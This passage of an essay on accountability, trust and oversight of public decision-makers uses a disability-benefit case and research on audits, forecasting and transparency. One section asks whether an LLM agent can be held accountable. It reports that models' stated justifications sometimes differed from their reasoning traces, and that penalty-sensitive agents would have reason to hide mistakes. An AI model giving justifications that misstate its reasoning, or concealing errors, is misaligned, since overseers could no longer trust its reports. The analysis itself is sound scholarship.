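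But outsiders don't know c. As Nguyen says, non-experts find it very hard to distinguish corruption from the pursuit of something subtle. He recommends occasional stringent public scrutiny, with experts otherwise on "a long and loose" leash. An occasional investigation could let the department estimate c without making every official follow the simple rule all the time.

### Should experts answer to other experts?

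Much of the harm comes from having experts judged by people who lack their expertise, so an obvious remedy is to have other experts judge them. Nguyen describes how a philosophy department might send samples of its students' writing to a philosopher elsewhere, who would rate them for clarity and insight. The reviewer could recognise good work without a crude measure. Because every department has its own history and specialities, the reviewer would still misunderstand some things, but fewer than a non-expert would.

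This arrangement can reveal that one department is worse than others, but it cannot reassure a politician who suspects the whole subject is worthless, because the reviewer is also a philosopher. Nguyen reports that some universities have responded to such doubts by moving towards measuring graduation rates and graduates' salaries.

Expert reviewers may also protect the people they review. Regulators sometimes hope for a well-paid job in the industry they regulate, and Keane's reviewer may be a colleague whose files Keane will review next year. The public has to either trust the reviewers or demand that they justify their decisions in simple terms, which puts them under the same pressure that the public removed from Keane.

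Nguyen suggests a partial solution for science, taken from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Anyone can see that bridges stay up, so we have grounds for trusting engineers. Engineers rely on materials scientists, who rely on physicists, so we also have grounds for trusting people whose work we could never assess. Joan's department has no such visible evidence of success, because a wrong refusal looks much like a right one. But outsiders can still check some facts about a review, such as who chose the reviewers, whether the reviewers have worked with the officials, and how often they disagree with the officials. The department could publish these facts without making Keane or the reviewers translate their judgements into lay terms. A disability charity could also appoint some of the reviewers, who would then have less reason to protect the department.

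Nguyen's argument is also weaker where experts lack some of the expertise a decision requires. A doctor who knows what a treatment is likely to do, for example, still has to learn from the patient what the patient values. Nguyen makes the same point about COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its developers had to decide whether to use data on people's social and economic position, which would make the predictions more accurate but could lead to longer sentences for poorer people. Nguyen sees little reason to think that experts in machine learning are also experts in fairness, so he considers transparency particularly justified in this case.

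Keane's expertise is similarly incomplete, because he needs facts about Joan's back that she can supply when she answers his reasons. So the critics' objections are much stronger against league tables and crude public measures than against an appeal in which Joan can dispute his reasons.

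## Whether a machine can be accountable or trusted

The scoring program could not take part in an appeal, because it gave no reasons and nobody could ask it for any. Suppose the department replaces it with an agent built on a large language model. The agent reads Joan's papers, decides her claim, writes the letter and replies when she writes back. It could also answer a tribunal's questions. These abilities may not be enough for the tribunal to hold the agent to account as it would Keane, or for Joan to trust or distrust it as she would him.

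### Bovens's conditions applied to an agent

The agent satisfies Bovens's conditions for accountability well where producing text is enough, as in explaining and answering questions, but poorly where it must be obliged to answer or face consequences.

Keane's job gives him a duty to answer the tribunal. The agent will answer if the department connects it to the tribunal and instructs it to. If it stops answering, the tribunal will write to the department, because the duty was always the department's.

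Explaining is easier for the agent than for Keane. It can write a page in seconds about the sixty-metre walk, and the department can make it log every document it opens. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, a proposal for software that can give and demand accounts, say such a log should contain the relevant facts at each decision point, the options the agent considered, its justification for choosing one, and the results. They admit there may be no provably correct choice about how much to record. Even a complete log wouldn't guarantee that the agent's explanation matches how it actually reached its decision.

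The agent can also answer questions for as long as the tribunal likes, but the answers come from a different run of the model than the one that decided the claim. The new run reads the log much as a new official would read Keane's notes. Some agents keep notes between sessions, but these are also records that the new run has to read.

The tribunal can find that the agent misapplied the fifty-metre rule, just as an engineer can find that a bridge is too weak. Whether the tribunal is then judging an actor or only a product depends largely on whether the agent can face consequences.

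### Can a model defend its decisions?

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested how well models explain themselves and answer questions. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas in which no option was clearly right, so there was no answer key. Each model gave a verdict in its own words. The researchers kept both the reasoning trace that came before the verdict and the justification that the model presented to the reader.

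Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then classified the argument in each text, using patterns catalogued by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and his colleagues. Each pattern comes with critical questions, such as how likely the consequences are in an argument from consequences. Claude rephrased the questions to fit the dilemma, and the model under test had to answer them. Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each scored the answers on whether the claims were acceptable, relevant, and sufficient to support the conclusion. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and human reviewers settled the disagreements.

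Of the models' 6,778 scored defences, only 18.2% failed on at least one criterion. On a scale where 0.5 means that a defence partially met the criteria, the models' averages ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 to 0.89 for GPT-5.4. The models almost never gave irrelevant answers, but none averaged more than 0.61 on whether its answers, taken together, dealt adequately with the questions.

Claude and Llama produced about two thirds of the failures. Claude failed in 54.8% of its scored defences and Llama in 50.6%, while GPT-5.4 failed in 1%. Part of Llama's result is an artefact, because it often ignored the format the researchers used to separate its reasoning from its answer. Claude graded its own defences, but GPT-5.4 graded them just as harshly. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but used more words like "might" and "could". The models usually qualified a claim once somebody had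 challenged it, and seldom contradicted themselves or abandoned their arguments.

In at least a fifth of the dilemmas, a model justified its verdict with a different kind of argument from the one in its reasoning trace. The justifications were also slightly harder to defend than the traces, though this may be partly because a model defending its trace had access to both texts.

Despite its title, the study measures only part of accountability. The models were not answerable to anyone and faced no consequences for answering badly. Nobody affected by the verdict was present. Their absence matters because the scoring counts a concession as a weakness. If Joan tells the agent about her three days in bed, it might reply that the walk should count for less. Appeals exist to allow such corrections, but the scoring could penalize the agent for narrowing its claim. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge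 this problem and recommend tests in which the people affected can accept or reject a concession.

We would also expect a skilled advocate to score high. The researchers cite work in which AI systems out-persuaded expert human debaters, and they report that models able to defend a verdict may still fail to hold a stable one. An agent might defend Joan's refusal one day and Doyle's award the next, and score well both times. A very low score is more informative. If a system contradicts itself or relies on false premises, it cannot give the tribunal a satisfactory account, so the test could reasonably serve as a minimum standard.

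### Correcting a machine and punishing it

If the tribunal finds that the agent was wrong about Joan, the department has several remedies, which Cranefield and Oren take from research on public services. It can correct the error by paying Joan her benefit, compensate her for the harm, sanction whoever was responsible, or make changes so that the error does not happen again. For an agent, those changes might mean retraining it, rewriting its instructions or withdrawing it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) also treats updating a system as a separate step that should follow the sanction.

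Distinguishing correction from sanction is useful because they work differently. Correction works on anything that somebody can alter, including a bridge. A sanction deters only a decision-maker who will still be there to suffer it, expects it when deciding, and has a reason to avoid it. Keane meets these conditions because he will still have a pension next year, knows that reviewers open files, and wants to keep his job.

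The run of the model that refused Joan ended soon after it sent her letter, while other runs of the same model continued elsewhere. If the developer retrains the model, the changed version will not be the one that made the decision. The agent could anticipate retraining in a limited sense, since the department can mention it in the instructions and the model may respond to those words. It is much less clear that the agent has a reason to avoid it. The deterrence condition, qS > B, requires a figure for how much the penalty harms the one punished, and nobody knows how to estimate this for an agent with no salary or pension.

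Developers train models with rewards and penalties, but these work differently from sanctions. Training changes the model itself, whereas a threat leaves Keane as he is and gives him a reason to act differently. Training is closer to the yearly dismissals that improved Keane's office even when nobody in it responded to incentives.

Engineers could try to build agents that respond to threats. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into tasks it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions. This could be useful where agents from different organisations have to work together and can't reprogram one another. But an agent with a reason to avoid penalties also has a reason to hide its mistakes. Keane has that reason too, but the department can't copy him into every office, as it could an agent. A developer who can make an agent respond to penalties might also be able to make it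 careful without them.

Correction alone is not enough, because somebody has to want to make it. Joan wants correct decisions and gains nothing from a machine's suffering, and Kun agrees that the purpose is better conduct in future and that punishment and reward are only tools. But the department may have a financial reason not to correct the agent. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 900 people a year a benefit worth £4,000 a year, and one in five of them appeals and wins. The other 720 refusals save the department £2.88 million. If retraining costs £1 million, the department is better off leaving the agent alone. A sanction would change this only if it fell on the department.

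### Relying on the machine and trusting the people

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the organisations behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argued that this is a mistake.

Ryan, like Baier, holds that trust requires the possibility of betrayal, and he denies that a machine can betray anyone. Joan could be confident in the agent, think it competent and be vulnerable to its decisions, but in Ryan's view she would only be relying on it, however well she could predict what it will do. The agent does not care that she is counting on it, and it is not a fit subject of blame. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* likewise concludes that medical AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy.

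Ryan accepts that trust has a place when people use such systems. Buyers on the auction site eBay rely on its software and trust the company to deal with fraud. Similarly, Joan would rely on the agent and trust the department. Ryan worries that calling the agent trustworthy will make it easier for the people who built and chose it to escape responsibility.

That worry is a good reason to be careful about the word, but it doesn't show what machines can or can't do. Ryan also limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, whereas a language-model agent can do many kinds of work. His argument still applies to such an agent if it feels nothing and cannot be responsible for what it does. Being able to do more tasks doesn't make it able to feel or to be responsible. But someone who thinks a future system will have both abilities could accept Ryan's account and reject his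 conclusion about that system.

### Machines with functions to fulfil

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think that accounts of trustworthiness based on good will or character are modelled too closely on people. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. On their view, a machine can have obligations because it has a function, in the same sense that a heart ought to pump blood.

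A machine gets one function from its designer's intentions. It may get another from its history, if machines of its kind did something useful and people kept making them for that reason. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detection program whose design makes it crash whenever it encounters a common type of tumour. The program works as its designer intended, but people keep making programs of this kind because they find tumours, so it is untrustworthy. When the two functions conflict, the one from its history overrides the designer's.

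The theory also covers when a machine owes people explanations. A credit-scoring system does because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores, but a diagnostic system may not, because most patients would understand little of the explanation. By this reasoning, Joan's agent owes her an explanation because she needs to know which facts about her back she should send.

In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) reply to the objection that machines cannot betray anyone. They use Katherine Hawley's example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches every day. You may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but he doesn't owe you any, so you would have no right to feel betrayed if he didn't. Trust involves the kind of expectation that a norm supports. A machine's function sets norms for it, so Kelp and Simion doubt that betrayal by a machine is impossible. They add that people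 ordinarily say they trust a well-maintained car.

People also call cars temperamental, so this way of talking is weak evidence that machines can be trusted. A heart ought to beat regularly, but nobody resents one that doesn't. Simion and Kelp offer a standard for judging machines, but those who think, like Holton and Walker, that trust involves holding someone responsible will say that this standard leaves nobody to hold responsible.

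Their critics J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raised a different problem. YouTube's recommendation system might fulfill its function by keeping people watching and still spread conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that such a system is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching. That reply would not help Joan. If governments keep buying benefit agents because they cut spending, an agent that wrongly refuses her may be fulfilling its function. One solution is to base the agent's obligations on the role it has taken over. It does Keane's job, so it should meet the standards of that job, regardless of how much the department hoped to save.

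Fei Song's *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) proposes, as a compromise, that a network of people and machines deserves trust if the technology is reliable and the people involved are trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even when every part of it works well. In the benefit case, for example, the officials may mean well and the agent may read every form correctly, but if the form asks for a single walking distance, it will still disadvantage people whose pain varies.

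### Machines that take part in accountability

Kun, like Cranefield and Oren, is more interested in how to build a machine into a relationship of accountability than in whether it deserves trust. In his account, the forum puts its questions about an AI system to a "responsible party", such as the company that developed it. The forum can discuss the answers with that party and impose a sanction, which he thinks accountability requires. He notes that proposals for AI accountability usually concentrate on getting information and leave out the discussion. He praises one audit of a company that sold hiring software, but even there the auditors reached their judgement without debating it with the company.

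Cranefield and Oren want the machines to join in that discussion. In their invented example, robots from several countries are helping after an earthquake. A delivery robot gives way to a rescue robot, meets an obstacle missing from its map, and arrives hours late with supplies for wounded people. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. It replies that its rules allow a request only when the map is at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour, sends a drone with the supplies, and postpones maintenance so that the drones can make more maps. When several drones then break down, a supervisor finds that the operator had failed to consult a technician.

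This story illustrates well what a machine's answers can contribute, since nobody could have found the faulty rule so quickly from the delay alone. But nobody punishes a robot in it. The robots explain, and the people change the rules and answer for the changes. In the benefit case, the agent could likewise give the tribunal explanations while the department remained accountable. The tribunal would have to insist on this, because a department with a fluent agent will be tempted to send it instead of a manager.

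### The responsibility gap

Holding the department accountable may seem unfair if nobody there could have foreseen what the agent would do. Andreas Matthias described this problem, known as the responsibility gap, in 2004. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could predict and control what it did. Matthias argued that when a machine goes on learning after its release, nobody may have enough control over it to be fairly held responsible for the harm it causes.

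In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it would choose its own targets, the commander did not choose this target, and punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, so he concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

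Ryan replies that a company cannot escape responsibility simply because its product behaved in ways it had not designed. Nobody can predict every decision Joan's agent will make, but the department could predict that some would be wrong, and it chose to use the agent anyway. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He thinks that pessimists, who want to halt the technology, and optimists, who want to bridge the gap, both wrongly assume that technology has created a responsibility gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. A chapter on *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI causes a gap.

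Kiener (2025) accepts that AI makes responsibility harder to deal with, but argues that there is too much responsibility rather than too little, because many people are responsible for the same harm. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, think that the dispute repeats an older one about the nature of responsibility, and that the technology is not the source of the problem. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. For instance, if only one of two equally deserving people can have the last adapted flat, letting a machine choose might be kinder than making an official carry the guilt.

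These disputes are mostly about blame, but Joan's more modest need is to know whom to take to the tribunal. A government can settle that in advance by making the department answer for every wrong refusal and compensate the claimant, whether or not anyone was at fault. The rule would not settle whom she may fairly resent. Without it, though, having many responsible people could be as bad for her as having none, since the developer can blame the department, the department can blame the official who approved the purchase, and that official can blame the developer.

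### The person nearest the machine

A department can also hold the wrong person responsible when an automated system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

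Suppose the department brings Keane back to approve the agent's refusals. He can overturn any of them, but 400 arrive in each seven-hour day, so he has just over a minute for each. When the tribunal finds that one was wrong, the department points to his signature and disciplines him. Formally, this meets all of Bovens's conditions.

Punishing him would do very little for the next claimant. A penalty deters carelessness only if being careful makes punishment less likely. Suppose he has one minute per file, and reading as closely as he can in that time lowers his risk of punishment for a file from 20% to 19%. To make the extra effort worthwhile, the penalty would have to be more than 100 times as bad for him as the effort, and he would still face a 19% risk of it after doing his best. The managers who set his workload could have given him ten minutes per file, so penalizing them would be much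 more likely to change how the department treats people like Joan.

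## Whether accountability makes people decide better

Keane has only a minute for each file, so he cannot do much better however closely anyone watches him. Most officials have more time. Defenders of sanctions expect being watched to make these officials careful, while O'Neill and Nguyen expect many forms of it to make them evasive or crude. Psychologists and economists have tested the question since the 1980s and found both effects. The result depends a lot on when people learn that they will have to answer for a decision, and on whom they must answer to.

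### What people do when they expect to explain themselves

The psychologists Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that it encourages self-critical thought only under special conditions. People have to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. They should also believe that the audience is well informed, wants an accurate answer, cares how they reached it and has a legitimate reason to ask. Otherwise, they may agree with the audience or defend what they have already decided.

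An earlier experiment, reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989), shows how these reactions differ. The researchers asked 325 people about capital punishment, affirmative action, university tuition and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They promised some people anonymity and told others that they would have to justify their opinions, on tape, to another participant. This listener was a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. Some people wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and others afterwards.

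Coders then scored the thoughts for complexity, from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment was barbaric scored 1, while someone torn between disgust at the crime and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3.

| Audience | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| A person with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
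| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People facing an unknown audience could not guess which answer would please it, so they prepared for objections from several sides. Tetlock and his colleagues call this preemptive self-criticism. When people knew the audience's views, it was easier to agree with them. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers were more liberal, participants who wrote down their thoughts before stating a position averaged 5.49 if they expected to face a liberal, 4.37 if they expected a conservative and 4.80 if they expected nobody. Those who had already taken a position could not adapt it to the audience, so they looked for reasons why they had been right. Taking a position simplified people's thinking only if they also expected to defend it.

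People conformed more thoughtfully than the researchers had predicted. They moved towards the audience's position only if they had first spent time writing about the issues, which suggests that they had considered the issues from the audience's point of view and partly accepted it.

There is no correct answer about capital punishment, so this experiment could not show that complex thoughts are more accurate. Other experiments measured mistakes, with mixed results. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites studies in which accountable people judged their own chances of being right more accurately and took contrary evidence more seriously. It also cites studies in which they put more money into failing projects or paid more attention to nearly useless information.

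In the benefit case, Joan appeals after Keane has refused her. By then he has a position to defend, so the tribunal's questions could expose his mistake and still leave him more convinced that he was right. The prospect of an appeal is more likely to help when he first opens her file, as long as he doesn't know which side the tribunal tends to favour. If he knows it usually sides with claimants, he may just award more benefits.

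Keane will probably know, because people at work usually learn what those above them want. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agencies, put agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He also warned against simply extrapolating from the laboratory to politicians, because they answer to several audiences at once and pay pollsters to find out what voters think.

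### Judging the method or the result

A department can judge Keane on how he decided (process accountability) or on how his decisions turned out (outcome accountability). Tetlock and Mellers set out the case for each while discussing how intelligence agencies should judge their analysts.

Supporters of process accountability think it unfair to blame analysts for events nobody could have foreseen. They add that people can manipulate results. At the food company H. J. Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing the dates of shipments and paying early for services, which cost the company money. An intelligence manager could similarly improve a unit's accuracy by having it make more easy predictions.

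Supporters of outcome accountability reply that analysts judged on their methods may put their effort into looking rigorous to their superiors instead of understanding the world. Judging results also protects a dissenter who turns out to be right, even if her colleagues complained about her methods. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* describes the choice as a trade-off, in which judging the process gives managers more control and judging the outcome encourages innovation.

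Most early experiments favoured process accountability. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which its advantage depended on the task. Process accountability helped when each piece of information counted separately, as when an official adds up points for each thing a claimant cannot do, but not when the meaning of one piece depended on the others. Joan's claim is partly of the second kind, because a sixty-metre walk means less if the person used a stick and then had to lie down.

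Even the advantage in simple tasks may not be reliable. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports two experiments, one with each kind of task, in which people had to justify a random selection of their judgements. This did not make them more accurate or change how they reached their answers. It only made them less confident in the judgements they had to justify.

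### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, which gave people little chance to learn from their mistakes. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer test, which ran from August 2014 to June 2015 as part of a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies. The main experiment had 1,850 participants, about 94% of whom had completed four years of higher education. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by a certain date. They gave probabilities and could revise them until the answer was known.

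All of them received the same training in forecasting. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability:

- **Outcome.** They received scores for accuracy, however they reached their forecasts.
- **Process.** They received a monthly score for their methods. Half of it came from behaviour that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons.
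- **Hybrid.** The two kinds of score counted equally.

A separate group had no accountability. The researchers compared it with outcome-accountable forecasters whom they had recruited in the same way.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. For a question with two possible answers, a forecaster who gives probability p to the answer that turns out to be correct scores

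(1 − p)² + (0 − (1 − p))² = 2(1 − p)²

Scores range from 0 for complete confidence in the correct answer to 2 for complete confidence in a wrong one. We can convert each group's average score into a probability by finding the p that would produce that score if a forecaster gave it to the correct answer every time.

| Group | Brier score of the group's averaged forecasts | Equivalent probability on the correct answer |
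|---|---|---|
| Outcome accountability | 0.277 | 63% |
| Hybrid accountability | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process accountability | 0.330 | 59% |
| No accountability (separate comparison) | 0.411 | 55% |
| Outcome accountability (separate comparison) | 0.282 | 62% |

The difference between the last two rows is the largest but the least reliable. Chang and colleagues say that these groups were not well matched and that people were not randomly assigned to the no-accountability group. That group also had no training, but this probably matters little, because outcome-accountable forecasters without training did about as well as those with it. A bigger problem is that the unaccountable forecasters received no feedback. The others may have improved because they learned how they were doing, whether or not they felt answerable to anyone.

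The comparison between process and outcome accountability is stronger because the researchers assigned people to those groups at random. Individual forecasters judged on process were about as accurate as those judged on outcomes on questions that appeared early in the season, but less accurate on later ones. Over the whole season, the difference was small and appeared on only one of the two measures of accuracy. Individual forecasters in the hybrid group did about as well as those judged on outcomes alone.

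These results are puzzling. In every group, people who reported using the recommended methods more made better forecasts, but the process group, which had the most reason to use them, was the least accurate of the three. Chang and colleagues suggest that people learn things from outcomes that they can't learn from any guidelines, and that people judged on their methods have less reason to look for these lessons. They also acknowledge that better guidelines might have changed the result.

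Process accountability did help people share what they knew. Other forecasters could read the written reasons and revise their own predictions. They did so after 10.6% of readings when the writer was accountable for process, 9.9% under the hybrid system and 8.2% when the writer was accountable only for outcomes. About 85% of the revisions made the reader more accurate, so a thousand readings would produce about 90 helpful revisions under process accountability and 70 under outcome accountability. Writers accountable for process persuaded more readers, but the average improvement in accuracy per revision was similar for all three groups.

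Nobody in the tournament could lose a job, so it tested scores and rankings rather than heavy sanctions. The forecasters also learned several times a month whether they had been right, whereas Keane hears about a wrong refusal only if the claimant appeals, so he would have trouble learning from the rest.

A later meta-analysis, *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), combined nine experiments, including this one, and found no reliable overall difference between the two systems. Outcome accountability did better by about half a standard deviation in the six complex tasks, while process accountability did better by almost one standard deviation in the three simple tasks. This fits the earlier findings, but results still varied greatly within each set of tasks. The meta-analysis also lists the same group sizes for an older computer simulation as for the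 forecasting tournament, which looks like a copying error. I would treat the pattern as a reasonable guess and put little weight on the size of the differences.

### Audits of village roads

The economist Benjamin Olken ran a field experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages to test whether accountability reduces dishonesty (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007). Each village was about to build a road with public money. Such projects normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before building started, officials in randomly chosen villages were told that their project would certainly be audited. The auditors would also present their findings at a public village meeting.

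He measured corruption independently of the auditors. His engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material had been used. His team also surveyed local prices and wages, calculated what each road should have cost, and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing money from about 28 percent to about 19 percent.

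Much of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain, because deterrence depends on the chance of being caught and punished, and an audit doesn't make that certain. The auditors mostly found faulty procedures, such as missing paperwork, which would rarely support a prosecution. Some officials also found another way to benefit, as relatives of project officials were more likely to get paid work on the road in the audited villages.

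Olken also tested scrutiny by villagers. In some villages he sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money, and in some of these he added anonymous comment forms. More people came and spoke, but on average this had little effect on how much money went missing. The invitations reduced theft from wages but not from materials. Villagers could tell whether they had received their pay, and each had a reason to complain if not, but few could tell how much gravel was under the road, and everybody shared the loss when some was missing.

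Audits therefore did more good than public meetings in this case, mainly because of what auditors could find out and do. But the experiment is better evidence about theft than about judgement. Officials already knew they shouldn't steal, whereas a careful official may not know how much weight to give Joan's bad days.

### Published audits in Brazil

In 2003 the Brazilian government began to choose municipalities by lottery, audit how they spent federal money and publish the results. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), used the lottery to study the 2004 municipal elections. The government published the results for some municipalities before the election and for others afterwards. Because the order was random, the two groups should have been similar apart from what voters knew.

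Where auditors found two violations associated with corruption, publishing them before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about seven percentage points. The reduction was about eleven points where a local radio station could spread the news. Mayors with clean reports did better where there was a local station. Voters therefore seem to have used the audits to distinguish between mayors, rather than turning against all of them.

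Audits can remove bad decision-makers, but the department also wants to know whether they change the behaviour of those who stay. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) found that mayors who could run again misappropriated about 27% less than mayors in their final term. Mayors were not randomly assigned to terms, although the researchers tried to adjust for differences in experience and ability. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) had a better comparison, between municipalities that the lottery had previously selected for audit and those it had not. It found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%, and it attributes most of this to the fear of legal action rather than to elections.

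Telling voters about politicians has not worked reliably in other studies. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, coordinated seven randomised trials planned for six countries, including Brazil. The researchers agreed on how to combine the results before seeing the data, so they couldn't report only the successful trials. Across the trials, they found no evidence that typical campaigns changed how people voted. These campaigns usually gave voters information privately, without the auditors and prosecutors behind the original Brazilian programme. The findings therefore don't refute the 2008 result, but they make it risky to assume that publishing a bad record will get a politician removed.

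### When it hurts to watch the decision

Nguyen worried about overseers who cannot understand an expert's reasons. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat found a problem that arises even if everyone understands everything they see. In his model, an expert wants to appear able, and an observer judges the expert's ability from his behaviour. Prat distinguished between observing the expert's action and observing its consequences.

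To simplify the benefit case, suppose that 70% of claims should fail. Half of the officials are able and read a file correctly 95% of the time, and the other half are weak and read it correctly 60% of the time. Nobody, including Keane, knows which kind he is. He mainly wants his manager to think he is able.

If officials decide honestly, able ones refuse 68% of claims:

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

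Weak ones refuse 54%:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

The manager sees only the decision. After a refusal, she should put the chance that the official is able at 0.68/(0.68 + 0.54), or 56%. After an award, she should put it at 0.32/(0.32 + 0.46), or 41%. Keane looks better if he refuses, so he refuses even when he thinks the claim is good. If every official does this, 70% of decisions are right, compared with 77.5% if they all followed their own reading. The manager also learns nothing about who is able, because every official refuses. Prat identified both the harm to decisions and the harm to the observer's ability to select good experts.

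Now suppose the manager later learns whether each decision was right. She should put the chance that an official is able at 61% after a correct decision and 11% after a wrong one, so Keane now wants to be right. Most claims fail, but when he reads one as good, there is a 60% chance that it is. He therefore does best by awarding it, which means he again has a reason to use his own judgement.

The model does not show that all scrutiny of actions is harmful. An official who might take bribes, for example, may need someone to watch what he does. The model also assumes that Keane cares more about his reputation than about Joan. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2023) surveys related problems in government and possible remedies.

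### Central bankers and their transcripts

The Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, provided an accidental test of this theory. Staff had long recorded its meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members believed that nobody kept the recordings in any form. In 1993 they learned that written transcripts existed, and the committee agreed to publish them after five years, so members now knew that outsiders would eventually read what they said.

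In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Prat compared how members spoke before and after the change, using software that sorts text into topics according to which words tend to occur together. Because the change affected everyone at once, they also compared new members with experienced ones. New members had less of a reputation, so they had more reason to worry about how they would look.

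After the change, new members seem to have prepared more. They covered more topics and cited numbers more often when the committee discussed the state of the economy. But they took less part in the debate over interest rates, which is the kind of conformity Prat's model predicts.

To see which effect mattered more, the researchers measured whether members later took up topics that a colleague had raised. New members became more influential after the change, so the researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity. But an influential remark can still be wrong, and nobody has shown that the transcripts led the committee to set better or worse interest rates.

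### Control that people resent

People may also work less well because they dislike being controlled. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this with a laboratory game in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give some to another player, the principal, who received two points for every one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice open or require a minimum gift.

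A selfish agent would give nothing when left free and only the minimum when there was one, so a principal who expected selfishness would always set a minimum. Agents gave an average of about 17.5 points when the principal set a minimum of 10, but about 23 when the principal left them free. Some selfish agents gave more when the principal set a minimum, but many of the others gave less, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust. Most principals seem to have expected this and set no minimum. Agents didn't reduce their gifts in this way when the experimenters set the minimum instead of the principal.

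Later experiments have found a weaker effect. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated two versions of the game four times with 476 participants. Their results largely conflicted with the original study. Some agents still gave less when principals controlled them, but usually not by enough to make control a mistake.

Keane also differs from the agent in having a salary and a duty to read the file, whereas the agent was making a gift. A minimum gift limits what the agent may do, while a reviewer asks Keane to explain what he did. The experiment is therefore a reason for managers to be careful about how they introduce a review, but a weak reason not to have one. It gives some support to sampling every official's files, which singles nobody out.

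### How to review Keane's decisions

To review its officials in a way that fits this evidence, the department could again have a visiting official sample twenty of each person's decisions a year. This time she would decide refused claims afresh from the same papers, without seeing the original decisions. The department would announce the review in January, but its officials would not know which files she would get or whether she tended to be strict or generous. Afterwards she would discuss the disagreements with them.

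The early announcement gives Keane a reason to criticise his own reasoning before he commits to a refusal. He also learns something from the second decision about whether he was right, which he seldom does now. The second decision reduces the problem in Prat's model too, since refusing everyone would no longer make him look able. The discussion adds some process accountability, which may help officials learn from one another, as it helped the forecasters.

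Checking twenty of each official's refusals could be enough to find the worst officials. Suppose, as before, that careful officials get 5% of their refusals wrong and careless ones 40%. If the reviewer is always right and the department acts when she finds at least four mistakes, it will wrongly suspect 1.6% of the careful officials and miss 1.6% of the careless ones. The real error rates would be higher, because reviewers make mistakes too. A reviewer who trusts any measured distance, as Keane does, would make the same mistake about Joan. The department would therefore need to tell reviewers about successful appeals. It should also sample awards, because otherwise officials could avoid criticism by awarding doubtful claims, much as some Indonesian officials replaced theft with jobs for relatives.

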